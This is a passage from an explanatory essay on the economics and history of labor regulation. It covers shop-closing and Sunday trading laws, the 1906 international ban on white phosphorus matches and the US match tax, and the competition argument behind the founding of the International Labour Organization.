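The results for profits give Marvel less support. Regulation hurt larger plants less, up to a point, but in an industry with average union membership and an average northern share, its estimated effect on profits was negative at every plant size. Regulation raised profits only where union membership or the northern share was well above average. Bartel and Thomas consider their profit data poor, and because they compare whole industries, they cannot directly observe a large firm taking business from a small one. Inspectors' bias against small firms, which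 was clear in the mid-1970s, had largely disappeared by 1978.

Firms' own requests are better evidence of motive, and American agencies publish the comments that firms submit on proposed rules. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, used machine learning to classify comments from 2003 to 2018 as support or opposition. Large firms had a 64.5% probability of opposing rules that applied only to them and an 81% probability of supporting rules that also covered small firms.

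Those two figures alone do not prove that large firms wanted to hurt small rivals. A large firm may reasonably object to a rule that exempts its competitors, just as a mill owner would object to shortening the working day only in his own mill. But Singla also compared comments by the same firms and on the same rules, and found that larger firms were more supportive when a rule cost small firms relatively more. That result is harder to explain as a desire for equal treatment.

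Singla estimates that federal rules cost the average small firm $9,093 per employee, compared with $5,246 for a large one. When regulatory costs doubled, employment rose by 1.4% in large establishments and fell by 1.5% in small ones. Until the early 2000s, however, small firms faced lower costs per employee than large ones.

### Votes, scope and exemptions

Self-interested supporters can help pass a law that reformers could not pass alone. The 1833 inquiry heard cost figures almost entirely from opponents of the ten-hour day. By 1844, Fielden could answer them in Parliament with Kenworthy's calculation that shorter hours would add only a farthing to the cost of a yard of cloth. Parliament passed the ten-hour law in 1847. Toms and Shepherd doubt that moral arguments alone would have succeeded so quickly.

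The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that favored Prohibition in the United States. Baptists opposed drinking on religious grounds, and bootleggers profited from selling illegal liquor. Self-interested supporters can affect what a law requires as well as whether it passes. In 1977, Congress made electric utilities fit scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even though some utilities were already cutting pollution by burning low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists wanted strict rules, and the eastern coal miners' union wanted scrubbers in particular because they removed the advantage that low-sulfur coal gave non-union mines in the West.

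Firms that would lose from a rule also bargain over its terms. The silk industry employed the largest proportion of children of any textile trade, yet it escaped most of the limits on child labor. Nardinelli argues that this was because legislators hesitated to restrict child labor in an industry that depended on it.

Exempting small firms spares them costs that they are least able to bear, but Singla's results suggest that it also turns large firms against the rule. If the exempt firms can grow or take on work from larger ones, they also become holdouts.

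## Why did competing shopkeepers ask for laws to close their own shops?

According to Hansard, Sir John Lubbock told the Commons in 1888 that some 250 drapers in one district of South London had agreed to close their shops earlier in the evening. A newcomer then opened a shop and kept it open late, hoping to get all the late business. His neighbor soon reopened in the evenings, then another draper did, and within a few weeks only the committee of the drapers' association still closed early. The committee resolved unanimously that only legislation would shorten the hours. Lubbock said the same thing had happened repeatedly.

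Shop hours are the simplest case of mutual restraint, because the rivals are local and anyone can see when a shop is open. The drapers didn't need an inspector to find out that the newcomer was staying open late. But they could punish him only by staying open late themselves, which ended the agreement. The threat of returning to long hours probably didn't worry him, since he had never signed and had few regular customers to lose.

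In 1886 a Commons committee found that many shopkeepers and assistants worked up to 85 hours a week. Lubbock's bill would have closed most shops at eight on five evenings and at ten on the sixth. He called it "the shopkeepers' own Bill" and had canvasses to support this. In Liverpool, 1,770 of 2,000 shops favored it and 200 opposed it. The Early Closing Association in London had long relied on persuasion and opposed legislation, but changed its mind after questioning 2,000 small shopkeepers in the poorest districts. According to a pamphlet in *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*, its counterpart in Melbourne had a similar experience.

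Campaigners gathered much of this evidence, and some of it was weaker than Lubbock suggested. Only about 2,000 of the country's 8,000 chemists answered a survey by their trade paper, and a third of those who answered wanted to be exempt from the bill. The Commons rejected the bill.

### Two-thirds of the shopkeepers

Lubbock, by then Lord Avebury, got a weaker law in 1904. The Shop Hours Act let a local authority fix a closing hour for one or more trades if the occupiers of at least two-thirds of the affected shops approved and the Home Office confirmed the order. Ending an order was easier, because the authority had to apply for its revocation once a simple majority opposed it. Suppose 60 of a town's 90 grocers, the minimum needed, voted for an order and the other 30 opposed it. If 16 supporters later changed their minds, 46 grocers would oppose the order and the authority would have to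 apply to revoke it.

Local authorities used the power sparingly. By June 1905, only Barnsley and Swansea had made orders, both only for hairdressers (Hansard, 1905). Two years later, the Home Secretary told the Commons of 112 orders in England and Wales, 92 of them for a single trade. They covered 9,000 shops and perhaps 15,000 people, when the country had about 800,000 shop assistants. Avebury counted 173 orders by July 1908 and thought the result satisfactory for a law that compelled nobody to act.

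Some councils refused closing orders that shopkeepers wanted. In a parliamentary debate reported in Hansard (1907), 24 of Dover's 28 hairdressers were said to have applied for an order, but the town council decided that they had not made out a case. A member of Parliament said in the same debate that the hours agreed under an order in Camberwell were no shorter than before.

Boundaries between local authorities caused more trouble. Salford lost its order because neighboring Manchester would not adopt one. London had 29 local authorities, so a shopkeeper might have to close while a rival across the street stayed open. Lubbock had warned in 1888 that if Manchester alone closed at eight, the late trade would move to shops just beyond the city limits. Glasgow did much better, with one order that covered 48 trades and reportedly 14,700 shops, leaving few shops nearby to take the late trade.

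Small shopkeepers were divided. In 1901, a Lords committee reported that they were as anxious for legislation as other shopkeepers. But Charles Masterman, the junior Home Office minister, told the Commons in 1911 that many small shops survived on what they sold after the large ones had closed, feeding on "the crumbs that fall from the rich man's table" (Hansard, 1911). An order that closed everyone at eight would end those sales. Lubbock had argued that customers with less time would shop nearer home, and pointed out that Newcastle closed early and still had 766 grocers. That is weak evidence unless we know how many grocers Newcastle would have had with later hours.

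### Changing what happens when nobody votes

Masterman's bill would also have limited shop assistants to sixty hours a week and banned most Sunday trading. Parliament dropped both proposals, but the *Shops Act 1911* made every shop close by one o'clock on one weekday each week unless its trade was exempt. A majority of shopkeepers in each class of shop could still vote to approve a common day for this half-holiday, and a majority in a trade could vote to exempt that trade from the rule.

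Under the 1904 Act, a town kept its long hours if its grocers did nothing. The 1911 Act made the half-day closing the default, and anyone who objected had to organize the vote. It also generally barred selling from a stall or anywhere else when the law required shops in the same trade to close, so a grocer could not move the goods into the street.

Parliament combined the shop laws in 1912 and kept the two-thirds requirement for evening closing orders. By February 1924, the Home Secretary had confirmed 1,086 closing and half-holiday orders in England and Wales (Hansard, 1924). Authorities had fully revoked 98 of these orders but replaced all except four of the 98. In 1940, 356 authorities had 1,065 closing orders in force, and only 29 of the orders covered every class of shop they legally could (Hansard, 1940). Shopkeepers could agree more easily within a single trade, where each knew his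 main rivals.

By then, national limits also applied. The government had imposed closing hours by a wartime order in 1916, without consulting shopkeepers, and temporary Acts had extended them after the war. Parliament made general closing hours permanent in 1928. They lasted until 1994, when Parliament abolished all limits from Monday to Saturday, as Doncaster Council's *Sunday trading* explains.

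### Who picked up the Sunday trade?

The *Sunday Trading Act 1994* kept a limit on opening hours only for large shops on Sundays. In England and Wales, a shop with more than 280 square meters of sales space may open on Sunday for only six consecutive hours between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., and must display its Sunday hours inside and outside. Smaller shops may open whenever they like, and Scotland has no such limits. According to the government's guidance, *Trading hours for retailers*, a shop cannot avoid the rule by closing off part of its floor on certain days.

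Some exemptions don't depend on size. Warwick District Council lists airports, railway stations, fuel stations, farm shops and shops that mainly sell alcohol. Supermarket chains also run convenience shops small enough to open all day, so a company that has to close its superstore at four may still serve the same customer at a nearby convenience shop at nine.

Germany had stricter rules. Its federal law of 1956 closed most shops at 6:30 p.m. on weekdays and 2 p.m. on Saturdays, and kept them closed on Sundays. Train stations and gas stations could stay open to sell travelers what they needed, and in practice local residents shopped there too. The government extended shop hours in 1996 and 2003. In 2006 control passed to the states, most of which removed the limits on Monday-to-Saturday hours. Sunday closing survived, partly because the constitution protects Sunday as a day of rest. In 2009,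 the Constitutional Court struck down a Berlin law that let shops open on all four Sundays before Christmas.

Unstaffed shops have since raised the question of what the German rules are for. Bavaria's 2025 law keeps the 8 p.m. weekday closing time but lets unstaffed shops of up to 150 square meters open around the clock, including Sundays, though municipalities can shorten their Sunday hours. Because the limits on opening hours do not bind these shops, they take trade from staffed shops nearby, even though no assistant loses a day off.

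Poland phased in a ban on Sunday trading from 2018, with exemptions for fuel stations and for shops where the owner serves in person. Post offices were also exempt, so convenience and supermarket chains began handling parcels and stayed open. From February 2022, a shop could use that exemption only if postal services brought in at least 40% of its revenue. One supermarket then presented itself as a bus-station waiting room. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Sklepy znów będą otwarte w niedzielę?* (2026) describes how supermarkets might also use rules meant for farmers who sell their own produce. Inspectors can easily see that a shop is open on Sunday, but they may have to examine its accounts to tell whether it is allowed to be.

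In *The Debate* (Moloney, 2026), the retail lawyer Caroline Green argued that Britain's Sunday trading limits are outdated because online sellers take orders at any hour and more than a quarter of sales now take place online. Online sales have grown for many reasons, so their growth doesn't show how much trade moved online because of the Sunday rules.

### The shop that already closes on Saturday

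Two American cases from 1961 concerned Sunday closing laws that burdened some competitors more than others. In McGowan v. Maryland, seven employees of a large discount store were each fined $5 for selling goods such as floor wax, a stapler and a toy submarine on a Sunday. The law let other shops sell tobacco, milk and gasoline that day, and in their county it exempted any shop with no more than one employee besides the owner. The employees argued that these distinctions were arbitrary and that the law established a religion.

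The Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Earl Warren accepted that Sunday laws had begun as religious rules, but held that they now served to give everyone the same day of rest. Maryland could have let each business choose its own day off, but Warren thought that would be much harder to enforce. An inspector would need to know which day each shop had chosen and whether it had closed that day.

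Braunfeld v. Brown involved Orthodox Jewish merchants in Philadelphia who sold clothing and home furnishings. Their faith required them to close on Saturday, and a 1959 Pennsylvania law then forced them to close on Sunday as well. They could trade five days a week while most rivals traded six, and one of them, Abraham Braunfeld, said he could not stay in business without Sunday sales.

The Court ruled against the merchants by six votes to three. Warren, in an opinion that only three other justices joined, reasoned that the law made the merchants' religious practice more expensive but did not forbid it. He also worried that an exemption might give them an advantage over rivals who had to close on Sunday, and that others might claim to observe Saturday to get the Sunday trade. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that the state had made Braunfeld choose between his business and his religion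 for little more than administrative convenience.

Warren's worry about competitors is reasonable, because a merchant who opens on Sunday, when most shops are closed, may gain more sales than he lost on Saturday. But exemptions can work, as in Britain, where the 1994 Act lets large shops whose owners observe the Jewish Sabbath open on Sunday if they close on Saturday. The merchants' loss also differed from that of a store that simply wanted more hours, because the common closing day closed most rivals for one day a week and left Braunfeld closed for two.

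### What happened when shops could open longer?

Lubbock told Parliament that early closing would not reduce sales by "a pound of tea or a yard of stuff." If he was right, longer hours spread the same sales over more time, and shops need more staff to make those sales. Studies have found that deregulation adds jobs. *The Employment Effect of Deregulating Shopping Hours* (Bossler and Oberfichtner, 2017) compared food shops in German states that relaxed their limits on opening hours in 2006 and 2007 with those in states that did not. Deregulation added about 0.4 workers per shop, or 3% to 4% of employment, and the increase came from part-time jobs.

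Italian municipalities adopted unrestricted opening hours at different times, so Rizzica, Roma and Rovigatti could compare places before and after the change in *The Effects of Shop Opening Hours Deregulation* (2023). Employment in the affected trades rose by about 3% and the number of shops by about 2%, with the job growth concentrated in larger shops. *Sinking the Blues* (Goos, 2004) used the repeal of Sunday-closing laws in American states at different dates and found a somewhat bigger effect, with employment in the affected industries rising by 4.4% to 6.4%.

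Some of those jobs may have come at the expense of businesses outside the affected trades. States and towns may also choose to deregulate when retail is already growing, though comparing them with places that kept their limits reduces that problem. There is less evidence on prices. Tanguay, Vallée and Lanoie (1995) found in *Shopping Hours and Price Levels in the Retailing Industry* that prices at large stores rose after Quebec lengthened shopping hours. They attributed the rise to customers' willingness to pay more at a large store once they could shop there at a convenient time.

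*Opening Hours and Consumer Behavior* (2026) measures what shoppers gained when North Dakota repealed its rule keeping most shops closed until noon on Sundays. It compares phone location data from before and after the 2019 repeal. Sunday-morning visits rose substantially. Some replaced visits at other times, to other types of store or across the state border, so the rule had been sending some customers to shops it did not cover. The average consumer gained as much from the change as from having a Walmart 1.4 miles closer. The study does not cover prices, wages or jobs.

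Judging by these results, limits on hours probably kept some people from part-time work they would have taken, including students and parents who could work only at weekends. But the studies count jobs and don't measure the value to shop workers of having the same evening or Sunday free as their families. The 1994 Act gave shop workers a right to refuse Sunday work, but in a reply that Moloney printed, Usdaw, the shop workers' union, said its members remained overwhelmingly opposed to longer hours and expected more pressure to work them.

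Small owners gained or lost depending on whether the limit applied to them. The closing orders of 1904 took away the late hours when small grocers had no large competitors. The 1994 Act reserves such hours for small shops, and Usdaw argues that they rely on the trade they get before large shops open and after they close. Italy's job growth was concentrated in larger shops, which supports Usdaw's argument, though employment is an imperfect measure of which shops got the sales.

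### Who wants the limits now?

In 2016, the British government tried to let local areas extend Sunday hours for large shops, but the Commons defeated the plan by 317 votes to 286. The Catholic Herald's *George Osborne says Christian conservatives formed ‘unholy alliance’ to block Sunday trading* (2026) reports that Osborne, then chancellor, blames the defeat on Christian Conservatives, the shopworkers' union Usdaw and supermarket chains. His account closely fits the "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern, in which moral campaigners and businesses that stand to gain support the same restriction. However, he lost the vote and has an interest in making his opponents look cynical. Scottish National Party members also voted against the plan.

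Large shops still disagree about Sunday trading. *Paul Smith and Selfridges bosses calls for Sunday trading hours* (Ingham, 2026) reports that André Maeder, the head of the department store Selfridges, asked in September 2026 for two or three more hours on Sundays. In Poland, a trade analyst quoted in Rzeczpospolita says that food shops have got used to the ban and want to keep it, while clothing, cosmetics and electronics chains want more trading Sundays. People who cannot buy food on Sunday will mostly buy it on Saturday, but someone who might have bought a coat on a Sunday outing may not buy one at all. The shopping centers' association says that trading Sundays do not reduce visits on Fridays or Saturdays.

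Polish shops may open on eight Sundays a year. A bill that returned to a parliamentary committee in November 2026 would let them open on the first and third Sunday of every month, and its opponents expect President Nawrocki to veto it if it passes. 60.5% of Poles surveyed wanted more trading Sundays, but only 27.5% wanted shops open every Sunday.

In October 2026 the Dutch government dropped plans for longer shop hours (Neerman, 2026, *The Netherlands halts expansion of store hours*), while Belgium was moving toward looser rules. Dutch municipalities will keep setting their own Sunday hours, so a town that keeps its shops closed can still lose customers to the next town, as Salford did to Manchester.

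## Why did the 1906 ban on white phosphorus matches succeed?

Nineteenth-century match makers used white phosphorus because it let a match strike on almost any rough surface, but it poisoned the people who worked with it. Doctors generally believed that particles entered the body through decayed teeth. The gums swelled, the teeth fell out and the jawbone slowly rotted. Doctors called the disease phosphorus necrosis, and workers called it phossy jaw. Surgeons sometimes had to remove the whole jaw. Britain had recorded 102 cases by 1899, at least 19 of them fatal.

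A Viennese doctor identified the disease in 1838. Most European governments first tried to make the work safer by requiring ventilation, separate workrooms, mouthwash and dental inspections, but cases continued. John Andrews (1910), in the *Bulletin of the Bureau of Labor*, describes a Danish factory that followed every rule and still had a disproportionate number of cases. In December 1908, according to Hansard, ten British firms still used white phosphorus. One had had five cases in five years, and the others had had none. The Home Secretary credited this record to an "elaborate and costly system of regulation".

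The cost of these rules made some employers prefer a ban. The Danish government reasoned that further precautions would burden manufacturers, while a ban would only require them to use a different process in the same factories. By 1895, Belgian manufacturers also wanted a ban, provided other countries adopted one at the same time.

### A quarter of a cent a box

Match makers had two substitutes for white phosphorus matches. One was the safety match, which Swedish manufacturers had perfected by 1855. Its head contains no phosphorus, and the striking surface on the box contains red phosphorus, which is harmless when pure. Red phosphorus cost more than white because producers made it by baking white phosphorus, and many customers disliked a match that would strike only on its own box.

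The other substitute, phosphorus sesquisulfide, made matches that struck anywhere and were practically nonpoisonous. It came from France, where the state owned the match industry and had to compensate poisoned workers. The government therefore had a financial reason to look for a safer material, and it banned white phosphorus in 1897, after its experts had found one.

The president of an American match company told Andrews that sesquisulfide added less than 5% to manufacturing costs. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss 1994) reports that a box of 500 to 1,000 matches typically sold for about five cents, so the difference was less than a quarter of a cent a box. The company had put thousands of boxes of the safer matches on sale a few years earlier, but customers didn't know about the poison and had no reason to pay more, so the company went back to white phosphorus. Andrews concluded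 that competition was too intense for any manufacturer to accept even this small disadvantage alone.

### What the convention required

On 26 September 1906, seven states signed a convention in Berne, Switzerland, against white phosphorus matches. The text, reprinted in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention* (1909), required each state to ban the manufacture, import and sale of these matches. Each government enforced the ban itself and sent the others its laws and reports. The convention created no international inspectors or fines, and after an initial five years a state could leave with a year's notice.

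The import ban protected manufacturers who obeyed. A German maker who switched to sesquisulfide could not lose German customers to a foreign maker still using white phosphorus. A chemist could test imported matches when they arrived, so Germany did not need to trust foreign factory inspectors.

In the earlier example of four firms, the holdout earned more than anyone else. The import ban reduced that reward by closing the members' markets to the holdout's poisonous matches, and each new member closed another market. But a holdout could still undersell the members in countries that had not joined.

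The Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* records when each state joined. An asterisk marks the seven original signatories.

| State | Ratified or joined | Bound from | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg* | November 1907 | January 1912 | No match industry |
| Switzerland* | January 1908 | January 1912 | Decided on a ban in 1898 |
| Denmark* | March 1908 | January 1912 | Passed a ban in 1874 |
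| Germany* | June 1908 | January 1912 | Factory rules had not ended the disease |
| Netherlands* | September 1908 | January 1912 | Decided on a ban in 1901 |
| France* | December 1908 | January 1912 | Banned white phosphorus in 1897 |
| Britain | December 1908 | December 1913 | Passed a ban the same month |
| Spain | October 1909 | October 1914 | Match monopoly |
| Italy* | July 1910 | July 1915 | More match workers than Sweden |
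| Norway | July 1914 | July 1919 | Had exported white phosphorus matches |
| India | December 1919 | December 1924 | Bought matches from Japan and Sweden |
| Sweden | April 1920 | April 1925 | Banned sale at home but not export |
| Japan | October 1921 | October 1926 | Major exporter to China and India |
| Belgium | December 1922 | December 1927 | Makers had favored a joint ban since 1895 |
| China | December 1923 | December 1928 | Bought matches from Japan |

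At least four of the convention's signatories had already decided on a ban, and Luxembourg had no factories that would have to change. For these countries, the convention mainly extended to other countries a rule they already accepted.

Britain refused to sign in 1906 but changed its position two years later, after cases of phosphorus poisoning had continued under its strict rules. The *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908*, which Parliament passed without opposition, banned both manufacture and imports and let inspectors take samples for analysis. Since private firms held patent rights over the substitute, the Act also let any match maker apply for a compulsory license on terms set by the government.

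### Why the exporters waited

Sweden banned the domestic sale of white phosphorus matches from 1901 but let factories make them for export. In 1897 the lower chamber of parliament had voted to ban exports too. The upper chamber refused, mainly because no effective substitute existed then and a ban without an international agreement would seriously damage the export trade.

Both reasons soon weakened. According to an account held by the Teylers Museum, Swedish manufacturers learned to make sesquisulfide matches at Jönköping, and from 1906 Sweden had an agreement it could join. Yet it stayed out until 1920, even though fewer than one in ten Swedish match workers handled white phosphorus and the country had 17 cases of the disease between 1902 and 1906 alone.

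The agreement did not cover the countries where exporters competed. Japan dominated the Chinese market and shared India's with Sweden. It had 209 match factories in 1908, and its exports were worth about $5 million in 1907, nearly as much as the entire American output. Leading manufacturers in Bohemia, Galicia and Hungary said they had long wanted to give up white phosphorus, but that foreign competition, particularly from Japan, had deterred them.

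India joined the ban at the end of 1919, so exporters would lose its market for white phosphorus matches five years later. Sweden joined within four months and Japan within two years. Japanese makers also had less reason to fear losing sales in China, because a 1908 boycott of Japanese matches there had shown that customers would buy nonpoisonous ones.

The loss of India's market probably mattered to both countries, but they also faced diplomatic pressure. In 1919 the first conference of the International Labour Organization, the body that took over such treaties after the First World War, called on all its members to join the 1906 ban. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reported that ten countries had joined before the war and 13 since the conference, which it credited with "a great fillip".

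That comparison somewhat overstates the conference's influence. Poland, Czechoslovakia, Finland and Estonia joined in these years, but none was an independent state in 1906. Finland had banned white phosphorus in 1872, so joining changed little in its factories. The war had also delayed diplomacy of every kind, and some countries might have joined earlier without it.

### The American tax

American match makers exported only about 1% of what they produced, so they had little to fear from Japanese competition. Their problem, as with child labor, was competition between American states. According to Moss, no state wanted to ban white phosphorus first, and Congress could not regulate manufacturing inside a state.

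Many people also believed that the disease had almost disappeared from the United States. Andrews was the secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation, a group founded by reform-minded economists. To check the belief, he and federal investigators studied 15 of the country's 16 match factories in 1909. About 65% of the 3,591 workers, and 95% of the women, were exposed to phosphorus. Andrews found records of more than 100 cases, 82 of them through visits to workers' homes around just three factories.

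Factory visits alone had turned up only 16 cases. Workers feared losing their jobs if they talked, and those who fell ill often left without telling even close friends why. Andrews traced 40 cases at one modern plant, and in 15 of them the worker had lost one or both jaws.

The Diamond Match Company, the largest manufacturer, held the American patent on sesquisulfide and had offered to license it to competitors on equal terms if the law banned white phosphorus. But the economist Henry Farnam, one of the association's leaders, recalled that Diamond began to help the campaign only after the association had documented cases of phosphorus poisoning among Diamond's workers. Farnam thought the company's dentist had overlooked the cases to keep his job.

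A lawyer, Miles Dawson, suggested using the federal taxing power, and Representative John Esch introduced the association's bill in 1910. But a prohibitive tax on white phosphorus would leave every other maker dependent on Diamond's patent. Some independent makers accepted licenses from Diamond, and when Congress asked why, their representative answered, "Through fear of impending legislation."

Diamond then transferred the patent to trustees, who asked President Taft to call on the company to abandon it. Taft did so, and Diamond gave up the patent on 28 January 1911, according to Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017). The company lost its royalties, but a law that bound all its rivals would let it stop using white phosphorus without losing sales.

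In April 1912, Congress passed the *Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches*. The tax was two cents per hundred matches, or 10 cents on a box of 500 and 20 cents on a box of 1,000. A box sold for about five cents, and a maker would have paid at least 10 cents in tax to save less than a quarter of a cent by using white phosphorus. Anyone who tried to evade the tax could lose the factory and be fined or imprisoned.

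The tax applied to manufacture from July 1913, but makers had until January 1915 to sell existing stock without paying it. Congress banned imports from January 1913 and exports after January 1914. Swedish factories made matches for export that they could not sell at home, and the export ban kept American factories from doing the same.

The tax depended on the same broad reading of Congress's powers as the later child labor tax, which the Supreme Court struck down.

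### The other treaty signed at Berne

On the same day, delegates at Berne signed a second convention, which banned night work for women in industry. It required a rest of at least eleven consecutive hours, including the time from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. According to EBSCO's *Bern Convention Prohibits Night Work for Women*, the convention covered businesses with more than ten workers, exempted family firms, and allowed night work in emergencies and where materials would otherwise spoil.

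A government could test imported matches for white phosphorus, but a customs officer could not tell from imported cloth whether a foreign mill had obeyed the ban on night work for women, because cloth woven at night is identical to cloth woven during the day. Even a neighbor who saw the mill's lights on at midnight would not know whether women or men were working there. Each country had to rely on the others' factory inspectors.

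The night-work convention attracted 14 signatures, twice as many as the match convention, even though compliance with it was harder for governments to check. Several states, including Britain, Belgium and Sweden, signed only the night-work convention. Several of its signatories already had similar laws, so they had to change little. Ease of checking seems to matter more for whether states comply with a convention than for whether they sign it.

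During the First World War, governments set aside most of their labor laws, and women's night work became common again, even in Britain. War factories needed workers at night, but no government needed poisonous matches, because safe ones cost almost the same. Workers also had more reason to object to the night-work rule than to the match ban. A match worker lost nothing when her employer changed the chemical, but a woman barred from night work could lose her job or her night-shift wage, and some socialist feminists opposed special protection for women because they wanted equal treatment.

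### Does the usual explanation fit the dates?

*Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated*, a review published in 1996, credits the American success to the prohibitive tax and the safe alternative. Switzerland's experience also suggests that a good substitute mattered. It banned white phosphorus matches from January 1881 but repealed the ban the next year after complaints about the quality of the alternatives. Its second ban, adopted in 1898 once sesquisulfide was available, lasted. The substitute didn't have to be perfect, since Danes had used safety matches since the 1870s and grown used to them. But a good substitute wasn't enough by itself, as Sweden's long delay shows.

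A small number of producers probably helped in the United States, where the number of match factories had fallen from 75 in 1870 to 16 in 1909. In Austria, where families made matches at home, the authorities missed most cases of the disease even though the law required reporting. Yet Russia, which had 102 factories and never joined the convention, almost eliminated white phosphorus matches by taxing them more heavily than others. According to official figures, it produced 449 million white phosphorus matches in 1906 and about 245 billion others. Andrews elsewhere gives the white phosphorus share as one in fifty, which is much higher but still small.

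The horror of phossy jaw gave reformers a strong case, but it cannot explain why the convention came in 1906. Doctors had known about the disease for almost seventy years by then, and employers and patients often concealed it.

Dependence on exports explains the late joiners better. Sweden and Japan, which sold matches to countries outside the agreement, joined only after the First World War. At least four of the seven original signatories had already decided to give up white phosphorus. The United States had few exports to lose and could act without joining. Belgium is harder to explain, because it joined only in 1922 even though its manufacturers had asked for a joint ban in 1895.

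The ban on white phosphorus matches did not end phosphorus necrosis in other trades. Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, investigated new American cases among workers who made fireworks or prepared phosphorus. Only three of the country's 57 fireworks factories used white phosphorus, and the 1912 match tax did not apply to them. Louisiana had banned the sale of such fireworks, partly because children mistook them for candy.

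## Why was the International Labour Organization founded on an argument about competition?

The idea that one country's low standards hold back reform in others was already more than seventy years old when governments banned poisonous matches in 1906. In 1831, wool manufacturers from Scotland and the north of England met to oppose a proposal for an eleven-hour day, a minimum working age of nine and a ban on night work for children. As Zandvliet (2019) recounts in *Trade, investment and labour*, they resolved that the proposal would raise their prices and help foreign manufacturers compete with them. Charles Hindley, a member of Parliament who supported the limits, thought foreign manufacturers should be bound by them too. He told a royal commission that labor conditions would be "as proper a subject of treaty with foreign nations" as ending the slave trade.

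Daniel Legrand, a Swiss manufacturer, developed the idea in an appeal to European governments in 1855. He argued that a factory law that applied in every industrial country would help workers without upsetting the competitive balance between the countries' industries, and he called it "the only possible solution".

Legrand was too pessimistic about what a country could do alone. Between 1880 and 1913, trade became cheaper and eighteen countries adopted more labor laws, mostly without a treaty. Arthur Fontaine, a French labor official, later explained that the public would not tolerate waiting for other countries before ending the worst abuses. International agreement became more important when reformers turned to "less serious abuses". On this view, a country can take six-year-olds out of the mills despite foreign competition, but competition may keep it from cutting an adult's day from ten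 hours to nine.

Data on working hours support a limited version of the competition argument. *Working Hours of the World Unite?* (Huberman 2004) found that growing trade before 1913 did not cause a general race to the bottom in hours, and it found only partial evidence of a race to the top. A preliminary draft of the same study (Huberman 2002) did find a race to the bottom in industries such as textiles, which faced foreign competition, unlike local trades such as bricklaying. The draft reported that long hours gave textile mills an advantage and that Lancashire's hours moved toward Italy's.

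### Italian emigrants and French tariffs

Fifteen states met in Berlin in March 1890 for the first conference of governments devoted solely to labor standards. They passed nonbinding resolutions on mines, Sunday work and the employment of women, children and young people. A British inquiry the next year credited the conference with some improvements in national laws, but governments showed little interest in meeting again.

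Academics, economists and members of parliaments took over, and at a congress in Brussels in 1897 they decided to set up the International Association for Labour Legislation, which began work in 1901. It was a private body funded by governments. It spent years studying a few subjects and then prepared the two conventions signed at Berne in 1906.

Some governments made bilateral agreements instead. France and Italy had fought a trade war from 1886 to the early 1890s that especially hurt Italian wine makers. Many Italians also worked in France, where they had less legal protection than French workers. In a settlement completed in 1904, France agreed not to discriminate against Italian workers and lowered its tariffs on Italian goods. In return, Italy promised to enforce a broad set of labor standards at home and strengthen its factory inspection.

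Italy gained benefits for its emigrants and exporters, while French manufacturers gained some protection from rivals who used cheaper, less regulated labor. An agreement that only limits hours offers much less to a poorer country whose long hours help it sell abroad. France's concessions gave Italy, which would likely have held out otherwise, a reason to accept stricter rules.

France could also withdraw what it had granted. Zandvliet describes a tacit understanding in this period that a country that improved its labor laws would not face retaliatory tariffs. Of eighteen pairs of countries that made labor agreements after 1900, ten also had trade treaties guaranteeing each other the lowest tariffs they offered anyone. An essay in Books and Ideas adds that two countries can negotiate such terms much more easily than a large group can. But a treaty between two countries doesn't bind a third,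 so if inspection raised costs in Italian mills, mills in Spain or Belgium could benefit as much as those in France.

### Justice, peace and competition

The peace conference of 1919 created a permanent body for labor standards, the International Labour Organization (ILO). Its constitution formed part of the Treaty of Versailles, and the preamble, reprinted in the US State Department's *Section I.—Organisation of labour*, gives three reasons for founding it. The first is justice, because working conditions caused "injustice, hardship and privation" to large numbers of people. The second is peace, because the resulting unrest endangered it. The third is competition, because "the failure of any nation to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle" to others that want to improve their own.

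Of these reasons, only the competition argument explains why a government needed other governments to change their laws. Justice is a reason to protect workers even in a country that exports nothing. The fear of unrest helps explain why governments acted in 1919, two years after the Russian Revolution, when they wanted to offer workers an alternative to Bolshevism. But a government could respond to either concern by changing its own laws.

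The founders treated that argument as obvious and did not try to prove it. When the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1922 on whether the ILO could deal with farm work, it accepted that fear of a handicap in world markets might delay reform in any industry. In 1927 Albert Thomas, the first director of the ILO's permanent office, argued that because conventions were meant to protect labor conditions from international competition, states had to accept "exact reciprocity" and could not ratify a convention while excluding the parts they disliked.

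An organization built on this argument needed the main competitors as members, but at first it lacked some of them. The Allies told Germany it could take part only after joining the League of Nations. Germany protested, and the first labor conference voted to admit it anyway. The United States hosted that conference but did not join the ILO until 1934.

The ILO later relied more on arguments about justice. Its 1944 Declaration of Philadelphia presents social justice as a matter of human dignity and does not use competition as the main reason for international action. The sentence about competition is still in the preamble to the ILO's constitution.

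### How the organization makes law

Each member state sends four delegates to a yearly conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes separately, so a country's delegates can oppose one another. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The constitution as amended in 1946, which the Parliament of Australia's *International Labour Organisation Act 1947* reprints, keeps these rules.

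If 100 states attend and all 400 delegates vote, a convention needs 267 votes to pass. If every worker delegate supports it and every employer delegate opposes it, it needs 167 of the 200 government votes. If all the employer and worker delegates oppose it, it fails even if every government delegate supports it. Employers' delegates are usually reluctant to support new standards, so conventions pass when workers and governments vote together.

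A government can vote for a limit on working hours at the ILO's conference and never accept that limit at home, because an ILO convention is a labor treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, or formally accept it as binding. Each government must put a new convention before its parliament, or whichever authority can act on it, within a year, or eighteen months in exceptional circumstances. If that authority refuses, the government has no duty to apply the convention, though since 1946 it has had to report on its law and practice when asked.

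Britain proposed that conventions should bind every member as soon as the conference adopted them, but the proposal failed. Zandvliet attributes such ideas to a fear that once one country ratified a convention, its competitors might prefer not to. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the ILO now has 187 member states and has adopted 192 conventions. Each state may choose which conventions to accept.

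### Punishing members but not outsiders

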